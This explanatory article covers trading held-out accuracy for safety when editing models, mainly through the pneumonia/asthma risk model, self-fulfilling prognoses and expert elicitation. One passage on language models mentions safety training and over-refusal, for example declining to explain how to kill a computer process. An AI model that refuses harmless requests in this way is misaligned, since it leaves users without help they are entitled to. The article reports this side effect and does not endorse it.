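# Deliberately accepting worse benchmark scores to remove behaviors experts judge unsafe

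## How a model can score well and still be dangerous

Developers of machine-learning models normally compare versions of a model on held-out data, which are examples not used in training, and keep the version that scores best. Occasionally they deliberately choose a lower-scoring version because experts in the field judge that the higher-scoring one has learned something unsafe. Developers face this choice with hospital risk models, credit scoring and the safety training of chatbots. An edit here means any deliberate change to a model's behavior made for a reason other than improving its held-out score. Some edits protect people, but others are motivated tampering, which serves the editor or a sponsor while being presented as expert correction. The two can look alike to outsiders.

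### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, physicians and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University worked on the Cost-Effective Health-Care project to identify people with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home. The disease led to more than 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). A model would estimate each new patient's risk of dying, and doctors would admit the patients at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics.

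The group had records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Clinicians chose 46 features (the facts about a patient that a model takes as input), such as age, heart rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and a history of asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for rules of the form "if these findings, then this risk". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give a typical example, that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk. They had already found that accuracy, the share of correct predictions, was a poor guide for this job. When they counted both kinds of error equally, the rules reached 89.9% accuracy by calling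 almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. When they counted a death among the "low-risk" patients as 30 times worse than a false alarm, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but 99% of the patients these rules called low risk survived, roughly the level the clinicians wanted.

The rule learner also produced the rule that people now remember the project for: a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that he and his colleagues took the rule to the doctors at their next meeting. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals treat them as high-risk from the start and often send them straight to intensive care, which worked so well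 that they died less often than other patients. A model that recommended sending asthmatics home because of that record would take away the care that had kept them alive.

This explanation is only probable, because it rests on the doctors' judgement as Caruana later reported it. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers don't include the rule or the number of asthmatics who went to intensive care. The pattern itself is better supported, because researchers found it again twenty years later using a different method.

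### Shelving the most accurate model

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of adjustable weights. The one the group trained on the hospital records had about 600 weights, and nobody could tell from them what the network had learned about asthma or anything else. In *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995) had improved on standard networks by 10 to 50% at predicting pneumonia risk, partly by training a network to predict several related outcomes at once.

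The group decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead, a standard statistical model that gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. If the rule learner had found that asthma lowers risk, the networks had surely found it too. The researchers could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about patterns that no rule had revealed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also get unusually aggressive treatment, a network might advise sending them home, and nobody would know beforehand. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight responsible and correct it.

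Choosing logistic regression over the networks is usually said to have lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who came to harm) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap of 0.09 is large. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) appears to be the source of these figures, which it gives as 0.863 and 0.774, but its details make the gap look less solid. The researchers used a different and smaller set of 2,287 patients, and they predicted "dire outcomes", which include severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as death. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when they trained it on 800 patients and dropped to 0.774 only with the full 1,601, which they suggest may be due to how they selected variables. The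 rule learner scored 0.851, statistically indistinguishable from the best network.

The networks led by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues compared all eight models on those patients in 1997 and found that the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. A readable model therefore performed slightly worse. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the same records to derive a rule for doctors, based on a logistic regression, that sorts patients into five classes.

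### What a readable model turned up in 2015

Caruana returned to the problem with new collaborators and a more accurate version of a method that statisticians had invented in the 1980s, the generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the heights of the curves:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because each curve is separate, a doctor can look at the curve for a feature such as age, and a developer can change it without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues also tried a version that adds 10 two-feature terms, such as age combined with cancer, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

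The score is in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of death. A probability of 50% is a log odds of 0, and 10% is about −2.2. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the pneumonia model, the age curve rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about +0.35 for those over 85. With a baseline of 10% and every other term at zero, the predicted risk is about 8% for a patient under 50 and a little under 14% for one over 85.

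On the old split of 9,847 training and 4,352 test patients the models scored as follows.

| Model | AUC | Can a person read what it learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (many small trees, added in sequence) | 0.849 | No |
| GAM | 0.854 | Yes |
| GAM with two-feature terms | 0.857 | Yes |

The models' scores differ by less than 0.02, and the readable additive models scored highest. Those models had also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

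This time the researchers could look through the other curves, and they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered predicted risk. The rule learner of the 1990s had shown neither pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and said they would remove or redraw both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

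The explanation for the chest-pain pattern, that these patients were already under a doctor's care for their hearts, may be wrong. The 1997 paper's list of the same 46 features has no "history of chest pain". It has "pleuritic" chest pain instead, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. If the two are the same feature, experts may have recognized a suspicious pattern but misread its cause.

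Other oddities came from record-keeping. The heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because the database used zero for both "normal" and "not measured". No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range where most healthy people fall, so the curve had no data to support it there.

### Why held-out data cannot expose the asthma pattern

A held-out test catches a model that has memorized its training examples, because chance patterns in those examples do not repeat in new patients. But the asthma pattern appeared in the test set too, because the researchers split one pool of patients at random. The asthmatics in both sets had gone to the same hospitals and received the same prompt care.

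Two models could agree on every patient except asthmatics, whom the first ranks below average in risk and the second above average. AUC pairs each patient who died with each who lived and measures how often the model ranked the one who died as higher risk. Because treated asthmatics died less often than other patients, the asthmatic is the survivor in most pairs that include one. The second model will put more of those pairs in the wrong order, so it gets a lower AUC even though it is the safer guide to whom to admit.

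Checking the predicted probabilities does not reveal the danger either. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of death should die. The Brier score, which partly measures calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. A low predicted risk for asthmatics matches the low death rate of treated asthmatics, so the first model scores better on this measure too.

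The trouble is that the test and the decision concern different quantities. The records allow an estimate of

P(death | findings, usual care)

while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs

P(death | findings, treatment at home).

The two may be close for many patients, but they are far apart for asthmatics. Ten times as many records from the same hospitals would only help estimate the first quantity more precisely.

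The project's members knew about this gap. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide ideal data, but they ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested instead giving a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

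Data that include outpatients only partly fill the gap. In the 2005 study, which covered both inpatients and outpatients, the best network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Five of those had dire outcomes, the same number as among the 280 whom doctors had sent home. From this, Cooper and colleagues estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year across US emergency departments. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. Such a calculation would count an asthmatic whom intensive care had saved as a patient who didn't need a hospital bed. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call their analysis preliminary.

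The pattern is still true. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many policyholders will die, given the care they usually get, should leave the asthma term unchanged, but the term is wrong for deciding which patients to admit.

### Edits against noise and edits against real patterns

The 2015 model contained a second curve that looked wrong, for a different reason. Predicted risk climbed steeply with age from the mid-sixties, leveled off around 90, and then dropped for patients over 100. A slide in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) summarizes this as "Age 105 is safer than Age 95". Very few patients in the data were older than 95, and the uncertainty at that end of the curve was wide enough that a flat line would also fit. The 2015 paper tentatively attributes the drop to mild overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted chance variation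 in a handful of cases.

An editor who removes the drop believes it is noise, an accident of sparse or faulty data. One way to remove it is a monotonicity constraint, a rule that the prediction may only rise, or only fall, as a given feature rises. With such a rule on age, no patient can get a lower predicted risk merely for being older. If the editor is right, the change should not lower the model's score on a large new sample and may even raise it. The editor can also test the belief by retraining the model on other samples and seeing whether the drop comes back. Caruana and colleagues proposed this test for a puzzling jump in risk at age 86.

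Deleting the asthma term, or changing it to raise the predicted risk, overrides a pattern that is really in the data but misleads for the model's intended use. Retraining on other samples will not support this edit, because the pattern will return each time, and the held-out score should fall when it is removed. The developer has to justify the edit with knowledge from outside the data set about how hospitals treat asthmatics and what the disease does without that treatment. A developer who defends the edit by calling the pattern a fluke gives a false reason for what may be a sound decision.

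How to classify an edit depends on the explanation for the pattern it changes, and explanations shift. Three have been given for the dip in predicted risk after age 100. The main text of the 2015 paper suggests that it may be due to overfitting. A footnote suggests that people who reach such ages may belong to a rare and genetically hardy group. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a 105-year-old with asthma and heart disease whom a model would rate as low risk, "because those patients usually get very high-quality treatment".

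If the first explanation is right, flattening the curve removes noise. If the second is right, the curve is correct and useful, and flattening it makes the model worse. If the third is right, flattening it removes a real pattern that would mislead an admitting doctor, much as the asthma term would. The change in test score will not show whether the edit is harmless, mistaken or necessary, especially with so few patients over 100 to test on.

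A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Its behavior is spread over billions of weights, so developers have no curve to redraw. They usually edit the model by training it further, for example by showing it how to decline a request for help with a weapon or rewarding it for answers that human raters consider safe. Removing dangerous material from the training text to make the model safer is also an edit. Extra training doesn't count as an edit if its only aim is a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

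An edit to a language model can remove noise or suppress a real pattern the model has learned. If a model inserts a stray advertising phrase into its answers because one web page appeared thousands of times in the training text, training the phrase away removes noise. A model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent has learned something true about chemistry and the texts that describe it. Training it to refuse suppresses a real pattern and might well lower its score on a chemistry benchmark.

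The side effects of safety training in a language model are harder to confine than those of editing an additive model, where changing the asthma term does not affect the age curve. Safety training can lower a language model's general ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. It can also cause over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a computer.

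## When a lower test score is justified

A developer who accepts a lower held-out score needs a reason to think the score is a poor guide to the decision the model will inform. There are several such reasons, and nearly all rest on factual claims that could be false. The most important is that a model can change the world it was trained to predict.

### The score describes the old policy

Suppose a hospital has treated pneumonia patients under some policy, written π₀, and now plans to let a model f guide treatment. A common arrangement is a threshold λ: treat patient x if the predicted risk f(x) is above λ, and otherwise don't. That rule is a new policy, π_f, and it gives the hospital two different averages to think about:

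test loss of f = average error of f(x) against the outcomes recorded under π₀

expected harm of f = average harm in the outcomes that π_f will produce

A held-out test estimates the test loss, but the hospital cares about the expected harm. An edit that turns f into g is therefore worth making if π_g will do less harm than π_f. The test loss is still useful evidence about patients whom both policies would treat alike, because their recorded outcomes are a fair guide to future ones, but it is misleading about patients whose treatment the model will change.

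This explains Caruana's remark that the unedited pneumonia model suits an insurer. An insurer's forecasts of deaths do not change anyone's care, so π_f equals π₀ and test loss is the right thing to minimize.

An invented example shows how much the two averages can differ. A hospital sends all 1,000 of its asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care, where 5% die. If they stayed home, 20% would die. Another 9,000 patients without asthma get ordinary hospital care, and 10% of them die. The hospital will now admit anyone whose predicted risk of death is 8% or more, and it will still send the asthmatics it admits to intensive care. Three versions of the model differ only in the risk they predict for asthmatics.

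| | Unedited | Asthma ignored | Asthma raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for asthmatics | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Brier score on old records, asthmatics only (lower is better) | 0.0475 | 0.0500 | 0.0700 |
| AUC on old records, all 10,000 patients | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.474 |
| Where asthmatics go | Home | Intensive care | Intensive care |
| Expected deaths among asthmatics | 200 | 50 | 50 |

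The unedited model scores best on both measures, but using it raises expected deaths from 50 to 200. Making the model ignore asthma saves as many lives as raising the predicted risk to 20%, and adds only a ninth as much to the Brier score. Ignoring asthma is therefore enough if the model is used only to decide whom to admit, but raising the risk matters if doctors will use the prediction itself, for instance to choose between an ordinary ward and intensive care.

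The 20% death rate for asthmatics at home is an assumption, because the hospital's records include no asthmatics who stayed at home. If it is right, the edit saves one life for about every seven patients admitted, but if asthmatics would do just as well at home, the edit fills 1,000 intensive-care beds without saving any lives.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A hospital might catch a bad model by testing it again once it is in use, but in the invented example this would happen only after patients had died. If asthmatics were sent home, the unedited model's AUC would fall from 0.526 to 0.454, because the patients it ranked safest would be dying at the highest rate.

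In other cases, a model's score rises as its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and keeps the treatment for patients likely to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

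Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumors, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but 20 without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.65. If the center stops treating the fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.75.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. Suppose the old policy treated everybody, the new one treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment never makes a good outcome less likely. Then the AUC cannot fall, even though a group that benefited from the treatment no longer gets it. The proof holds however well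 the model scored on the old data. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects.

A model that helps patients can also score worse after deployment. If it flags high-risk patients who then get an effective treatment and survive, its predictions look less accurate, and a hospital that watches only the AUC might withdraw a model that is saving lives. Calibration can mislead in the same way. A second theorem in the same paper shows that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference. Requiring calibration both before and after deployment therefore rules out any model that changes outcomes.

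These proofs cover only the case of one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and an old policy that treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and even the pneumonia records included patients from both intensive care and ordinary wards. The results are best read as proof that a good score after deployment does not establish safety, rather than as an estimate of how many deployed models are harmful. *From algorithms to action* argues that many published cancer models could be harmful, and that the checklist the American Joint Committee on Cancer uses to endorse risk models would not catch them.

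Self-fulfilling predictions also contaminate the data that an editor might use to check a suspicious pattern. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model might be used to advise against offering ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would be getting it. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. An editor checking whether a pattern is real should also look for data from places that never used the model.

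### Treatments and labels that mislead

The asthma edit rests on the claim that special care in the past hid the danger of asthma. Treatment may commonly hide danger in this way. Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* reports that heart disease and an obstructed airway also lowered predicted risk in the pneumonia data. Evidence about patients who didn't receive the special care could refute the claim. If asthmatics treated at home died no more often than other people treated at home, the edit would no longer be justified.

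Poor treatment can mislead in the opposite direction. If a group of patients has always received worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a hospital short of resources might then withhold an effective treatment from these patients because their predicted outcomes are poor. Here the edit would raise their predicted chances, and anyone defending it would have to show that they do as well as others when they get the same care.

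An edit can also be justified when the data record a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Judges want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only who was arrested again. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a feature can improve predictions of the stand-in while making predictions of the real outcome worse.

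In one thought experiment, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, they are also less likely to offend in future, but still more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will use their address to raise their predicted risk, when it should lower it.

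The general rule compares two covariances, which measure whether quantities rise and fall together. Let Z be the doubtful feature, X the other features, Y the real outcome and Y′ the recorded one. If

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs,

and the model's predictions are linear in Z, then dropping Z does not increase the average squared error on Y, and in general reduces it. The editor can work out the sign for Y′ from the data, but the sign for Y usually has to be assumed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran into this themselves. They had 25,918 felony arrest cases from one US county but no record of undetected crime, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how strongly neighborhood affects behavior.

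This justification for an edit fails if a sample that records the real outcome shows that the two signs agree. It also fails if the stand-in differs from the truth only by independent random error, because extra features then generally help predict both.

### Unequal costs, thin data and duties

Accuracy weights a missed death and an unnecessary admission equally. If a missed death is c times worse, then sending home a patient with risk p has an expected harm of c × p, and admitting the same patient has an expected harm of 1 − p. Sending the patient home is less harmful on average only if p is below 1/(1 + c). This cutoff is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and about 3% when a missed death is 30 times worse.

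How far to go is a value judgement, and results from the pneumonia project's rule learner illustrate the tradeoff. When Ambrosino and colleagues raised the ratio from 20 to 30, the low-risk group lost 20 patients who had died and 437 who had survived. At a ratio of 80, only one patient who had died remained, but the group had shrunk to 7% of all patients. If a model gives probabilities, the developer can often move the cutoff instead of editing the model. Developers can test this justification directly on old data, provided that past treatment has not distorted the data. If the new version does no better once errors are weighted by their agreed severity, then unequal severity does not justify the lower score.

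Chatbot developers face a similar tradeoff, because a chemistry benchmark gives the same credit for a correct answer about a nerve agent as for one about soap.

An editor may also believe that a pattern arose by chance from too little data, as with the apparently low risk of pneumonia patients older than 100. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) compared models predicting ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment, with and without expert monotonicity constraints on nine features. One such constraint was that predicted survival may not rise with cancer stage. The constrained models scored higher when trained on only 100 or 200 patients, and about the same as the unconstrained models when trained on more, up to 8,000.

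Sparse data did not explain everything the constraints removed. A model trained on 68,345 patients still had bumps in its curves that clinicians considered wrong, including some in ranges with many patients. An editor who blames sparse data should check whether the data are sparse at that point and whether the pattern returns in a new sample.

Legal and professional duties are a different kind of reason because they can justify a lower score even when the pattern is real, relevant and correctly measured. For example, the law may forbid a lender to use such a pattern. The pneumonia researchers gave up their networks' higher scores partly because of the duty to do no harm. Test data cannot refute a duty, but a critic can still show that the rule does not apply to this use of the model, or that the edit fails to satisfy it because other features carry the same information.

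### Models that tie

Sometimes experts object to one model when another with the same score is available. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They found models with nearly equal scores that behaved differently under further tests, in fields including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In the prostate cancer study, a constrained and an unconstrained model both had an AUC of 0.77, but their curves for cancer stage were visibly different.

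D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring model must have the flaw, and cite the pneumonia work as an example. Another example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's opinion, so they help on the test, but they will be missing if the program is used before a doctor examines the patient.

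A developer can often tell the two situations apart by retraining the model, say ten times with different seeds. If all ten versions score about the same and the flaw appears in only four, the developer can choose one of the other six without sacrificing accuracy. If the flaw appears in all ten, it probably comes from the data, and the developer needs a fresh sample to learn whether it is an accident of that data set or a real pattern. A developer who accepts a much lower score without first looking for a safer model among those that score equally well may be giving up accuracy unnecessarily.

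### The case for leaving the pattern alone

The lower death rate among patients with asthma may be a real effect. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied 2,469 people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All were in intensive care, so a policy of admitting asthmatics there more readily could not explain a difference in their death rates. Of the 125 patients with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, their death rate was still about 35% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 56%. The 17 patients with an acute flare-up of asthma showed no such advantage. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of the immune responses behind asthma may also help the body fight infection.

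*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled studies of COVID-19 patients and found 22% lower odds of death among those with asthma. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found that, among women hospitalized with pneumonia and COPD, those who also had asthma were less likely to die in hospital. The paper suggests that these patients may have been less ill on arrival.

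The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data may therefore be partly biological, and the doctors' explanation may be incomplete. This is a reason not to claim confidently that asthma makes pneumonia deadlier, and perhaps to remove the asthma term rather than reverse it. It is a weaker reason to keep the term in a model used to decide admissions, because none of these studies shows how asthmatics with ordinary pneumonia fare without hospital care.

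Editing a model can also hide a problem with patient care. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realizing it. If they do, an editor who smooths out the jump removes evidence that the hospital should see. Simplification by experts can lower a model's test score even when safety is not at stake. When the researchers replaced exact measurements with ranges that medical experts had drawn up for older methods, such as ages 84 to 88, the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

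Better data or a better prediction target would often be preferable to an edit. If the real outcome was recorded, the developer can train the model on that instead of a stand-in. A hospital can also ask for a model that predicts each patient's risk under each possible treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this approach, but it requires either large randomized trials or records detailed enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others. The pneumonia records include no patients treated at home, so reanalyzing them could not reveal the risk of home treatment. An edit is easiest to defend in a case like this, when a decision is due and the right data do not exist.

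### Questions to answer before an edit

1. Whose treatment, loan or answer will change because of this model? If nobody's will, as with the insurer's forecast, the ordinary test score is probably the right guide.
2. What were people doing when the data were collected, and did an earlier model influence them?
3. What explains the pattern, and what finding would make the editor abandon that explanation?
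4. Does the pattern return with a new random seed, and in a new sample from somewhere else?
5. Where does the replacement value come from? Deleting a term also amounts to a claim, namely that the feature makes no difference.
6. If the edit is wrong, who is harmed and how badly? In the invented example a wrong edit wastes intensive-care beds, while wrongly leaving the model alone costs 150 lives.
7. Would a different cutoff, a better label or another model with the same score solve the problem without an edit?

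## Collecting and checking expert judgement

The doctors on the pneumonia project explained the asthma rule at a meeting, after the researchers showed it to them. That conversation exposed the danger, but a meeting is a poor way to gather evidence for editing a model. The most senior person may speak first and sway the others, and almost anyone can think of a reason for a pattern once they have seen it. A developer who plans to give up test accuracy on expert advice should be able to show what each expert believed beforehand, how many agreed, and whether the edited model does what they asked.

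### Turning an objection into a requirement

Nobody can test "this looks wrong". A testable requirement names the feature, the direction, the patients it covers and the decision the model will inform. For asthma it could be

f(x, asthma) ≥ f(x, no asthma) for every patient x,

where f is the predicted risk of death and x stands for everything else in the patient's record. To check it, the developer goes through the test patients, changes the asthma entry from "no" to "yes", and looks for anyone whose predicted risk falls. An average over all patients isn't enough, because a model can raise the risk for most of them and lower it for a few.

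The developer needs to word questions to the experts just as carefully. If the developer asks whether asthmatics with pneumonia die more often, a doctor thinking of the hospital's own patients can truthfully say no. A better question is which of two pneumonia patients, identical except that one has asthma, would be in more danger at home.

Experts should answer separately, in writing, and before they see any model. For each feature, they can say whether it raises the risk, lowers it or has no consistent effect, how confident they are, why, and what finding would change their minds. A questionnaire covering all 46 pneumonia features would probably have caught the asthma pattern, but it would have missed the jump in risk at age 86, because nobody would think to rule that out in advance. A second round in which experts look at the model's curves is still useful, but the developer should record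 objections from that round separately, since they may reflect hindsight.

Before reading the experts' answers, the developer should also decide how many experts must agree for an edit to be made. Otherwise, the developer can pick whichever threshold permits the edit they already wanted. If five experts chose at random among "raises", "lowers" and "no consistent effect", at least three would agree on "raises" or on "lowers" for 42% of the features. Requiring at least four to agree reduces this to 9%.

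When experts disagree about a feature, the developer should normally leave it alone and note the dispute. Two doctors may disagree because their hospitals treat patients differently, in which case a constraint could be right for only one of them. The model will keep using whatever it learned about a feature that is left alone. If that could lead to deaths, doctors can decide the affected cases without the model until there is better evidence.

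A completed record for asthma might look like this, with invented answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Asthma must not lower the predicted risk of death |
| Decision | Whether to send an adult with pneumonia home |
| Answers before seeing the model | Four "more danger at home", one "no consistent effect" |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 |
| Agreement rule, set in advance | At least four of five |
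| Reason | Hospitals treat asthmatics sooner and more intensively |
| What would overturn it | Asthmatics treated at home die no more often than other home patients |

### The Stanford prostate cancer survey

Vallon and colleagues followed several of these steps in their study of prostate cancer. They used the records of 85,432 US patients who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy. The models used 23 features to predict which patients would be alive ten years after treatment, and about three-quarters were.

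Before adding any constraints, the engineers surveyed five clinicians on how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the features for which a majority chose the same direction, then settled the list with their main clinical collaborator, who is a senior author of the paper. Nine features remained: age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood, and two grades for how abnormal the cancer cells look. The constraints allowed predicted survival only to fall or stay level as any of these features rose.

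A majority of five can be just three to two, and giving one colleague so much influence over the list makes the survey less independent. But these nine features are standard warning signs in cancer care, so this was an easy test of the procedure. The engineers left the other 14 features, such as income and type of hospital, unconstrained.

They then trained boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and can reject any split that breaks a monotonicity rule. With the full training data, the AUC was 0.77 with or without these constraints, which helped only with 100 or 200 training patients. They compared the models on 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes. Even when their scores matched, the constrained and unconstrained models gave individual patients different predictions.

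Vallon and colleagues tested whether the data were so uninformative that no constraint would have lowered the score. They reversed all nine rules, so that predicted survival had to rise with age, cancer stage and so on. The reversed model scored significantly worse at every size, which shows that the clinicians' directions were informative.

This reversal test suits edits that correct for noise, where experts and data should agree once there are enough data. It would give the wrong answer about asthma, because the reversed rule would score better on the hospital records. The prostate study shows that developers can sometimes satisfy experts without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show when they should accept a loss.

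### Choosing between two explanations

The same researchers next asked whether clinicians could recognize the constrained model from its explanations. If they could, developers might use clinicians' preferences to improve risk models, much as they use human ratings to train chatbots.

Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient they saw two bar charts, one from each model, showing the five features that had contributed most to the prediction and whether each had raised or lowered it. The charts used SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature. The clinicians first watched a ten-minute video and took a short comprehension test. They didn't know how the two models differed.

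The researchers measured how far apart the two explanations were by adding up the absolute differences between the features' contributions:

SHAP distance = Σ |contribution in model A − contribution in model B|

Clinicians were more likely to pick the constrained model when this distance was larger. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of picking it by about 1.34 (log-odds coefficient 0.2947, p = 0.031). The standard error of 0.137 implies a 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio from about 1.03 to 1.76.

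Overall, however, the clinicians picked the constrained model for only 47.7% of patients (confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were no more confident when they chose it, averaging 2.62 on a five-point scale against 2.65 when they chose the other model. If they favored the constrained model more as the distance grew but picked it less than half the time overall, they must have tended to prefer the unconstrained model when the explanations were similar. The regression is evidence that large differences influence clinicians' choices, but it doesn't show that clinicians can reliably identify the model that follows their own rules.

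The result was poor even though the researchers had made the task easier by choosing pairs of models with unusually different explanations and drawing half the patients from those on whom each pair differed most. One likely reason is that people can only see that a model breaks a monotonicity rule by comparing patients. A chart for one 70-year-old can show that age lowered his predicted survival, but not that the model would give him a better chance at 75.

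The experiment has other limits. Only one clinician judged each patient, so nobody knows whether two clinicians would have agreed. Every model was trained on data from just 400 patients, and the researchers tried only one kind of explanation.

### Twelve doctors and eight curves

Showing experts a whole curve should make a suspicious pattern easier to spot. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested this with twelve doctors at a German university hospital. The researchers trained an additive model on intensive-care records from Boston to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours. They then chose eight of its curves and two-feature maps, four that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

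The doctors could read the curves fairly well. They judged 83% of 360 yes-or-no statements about them correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Specialists got 89% right and doctors still in training 78%. The doctors' median confidence was "certain", yet they got 17% of the statements wrong, which suggests that some didn't realize when they had misread a curve.

The doctors' agreement about which curves to keep was no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected a low figure because the question "Would you include this risk function?" leaves so much room for interpretation. Some doctors accepted most curves and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only curves that matched what they knew.

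The study was small, with twelve doctors from one department, and these German speakers answered a questionnaire in English. But it is still a strong warning against asking experts simply to approve or reject parts of a model. A narrower question, such as whether the risk should rise between two values, would at least stop doctors from applying different standards of proof without saying so.

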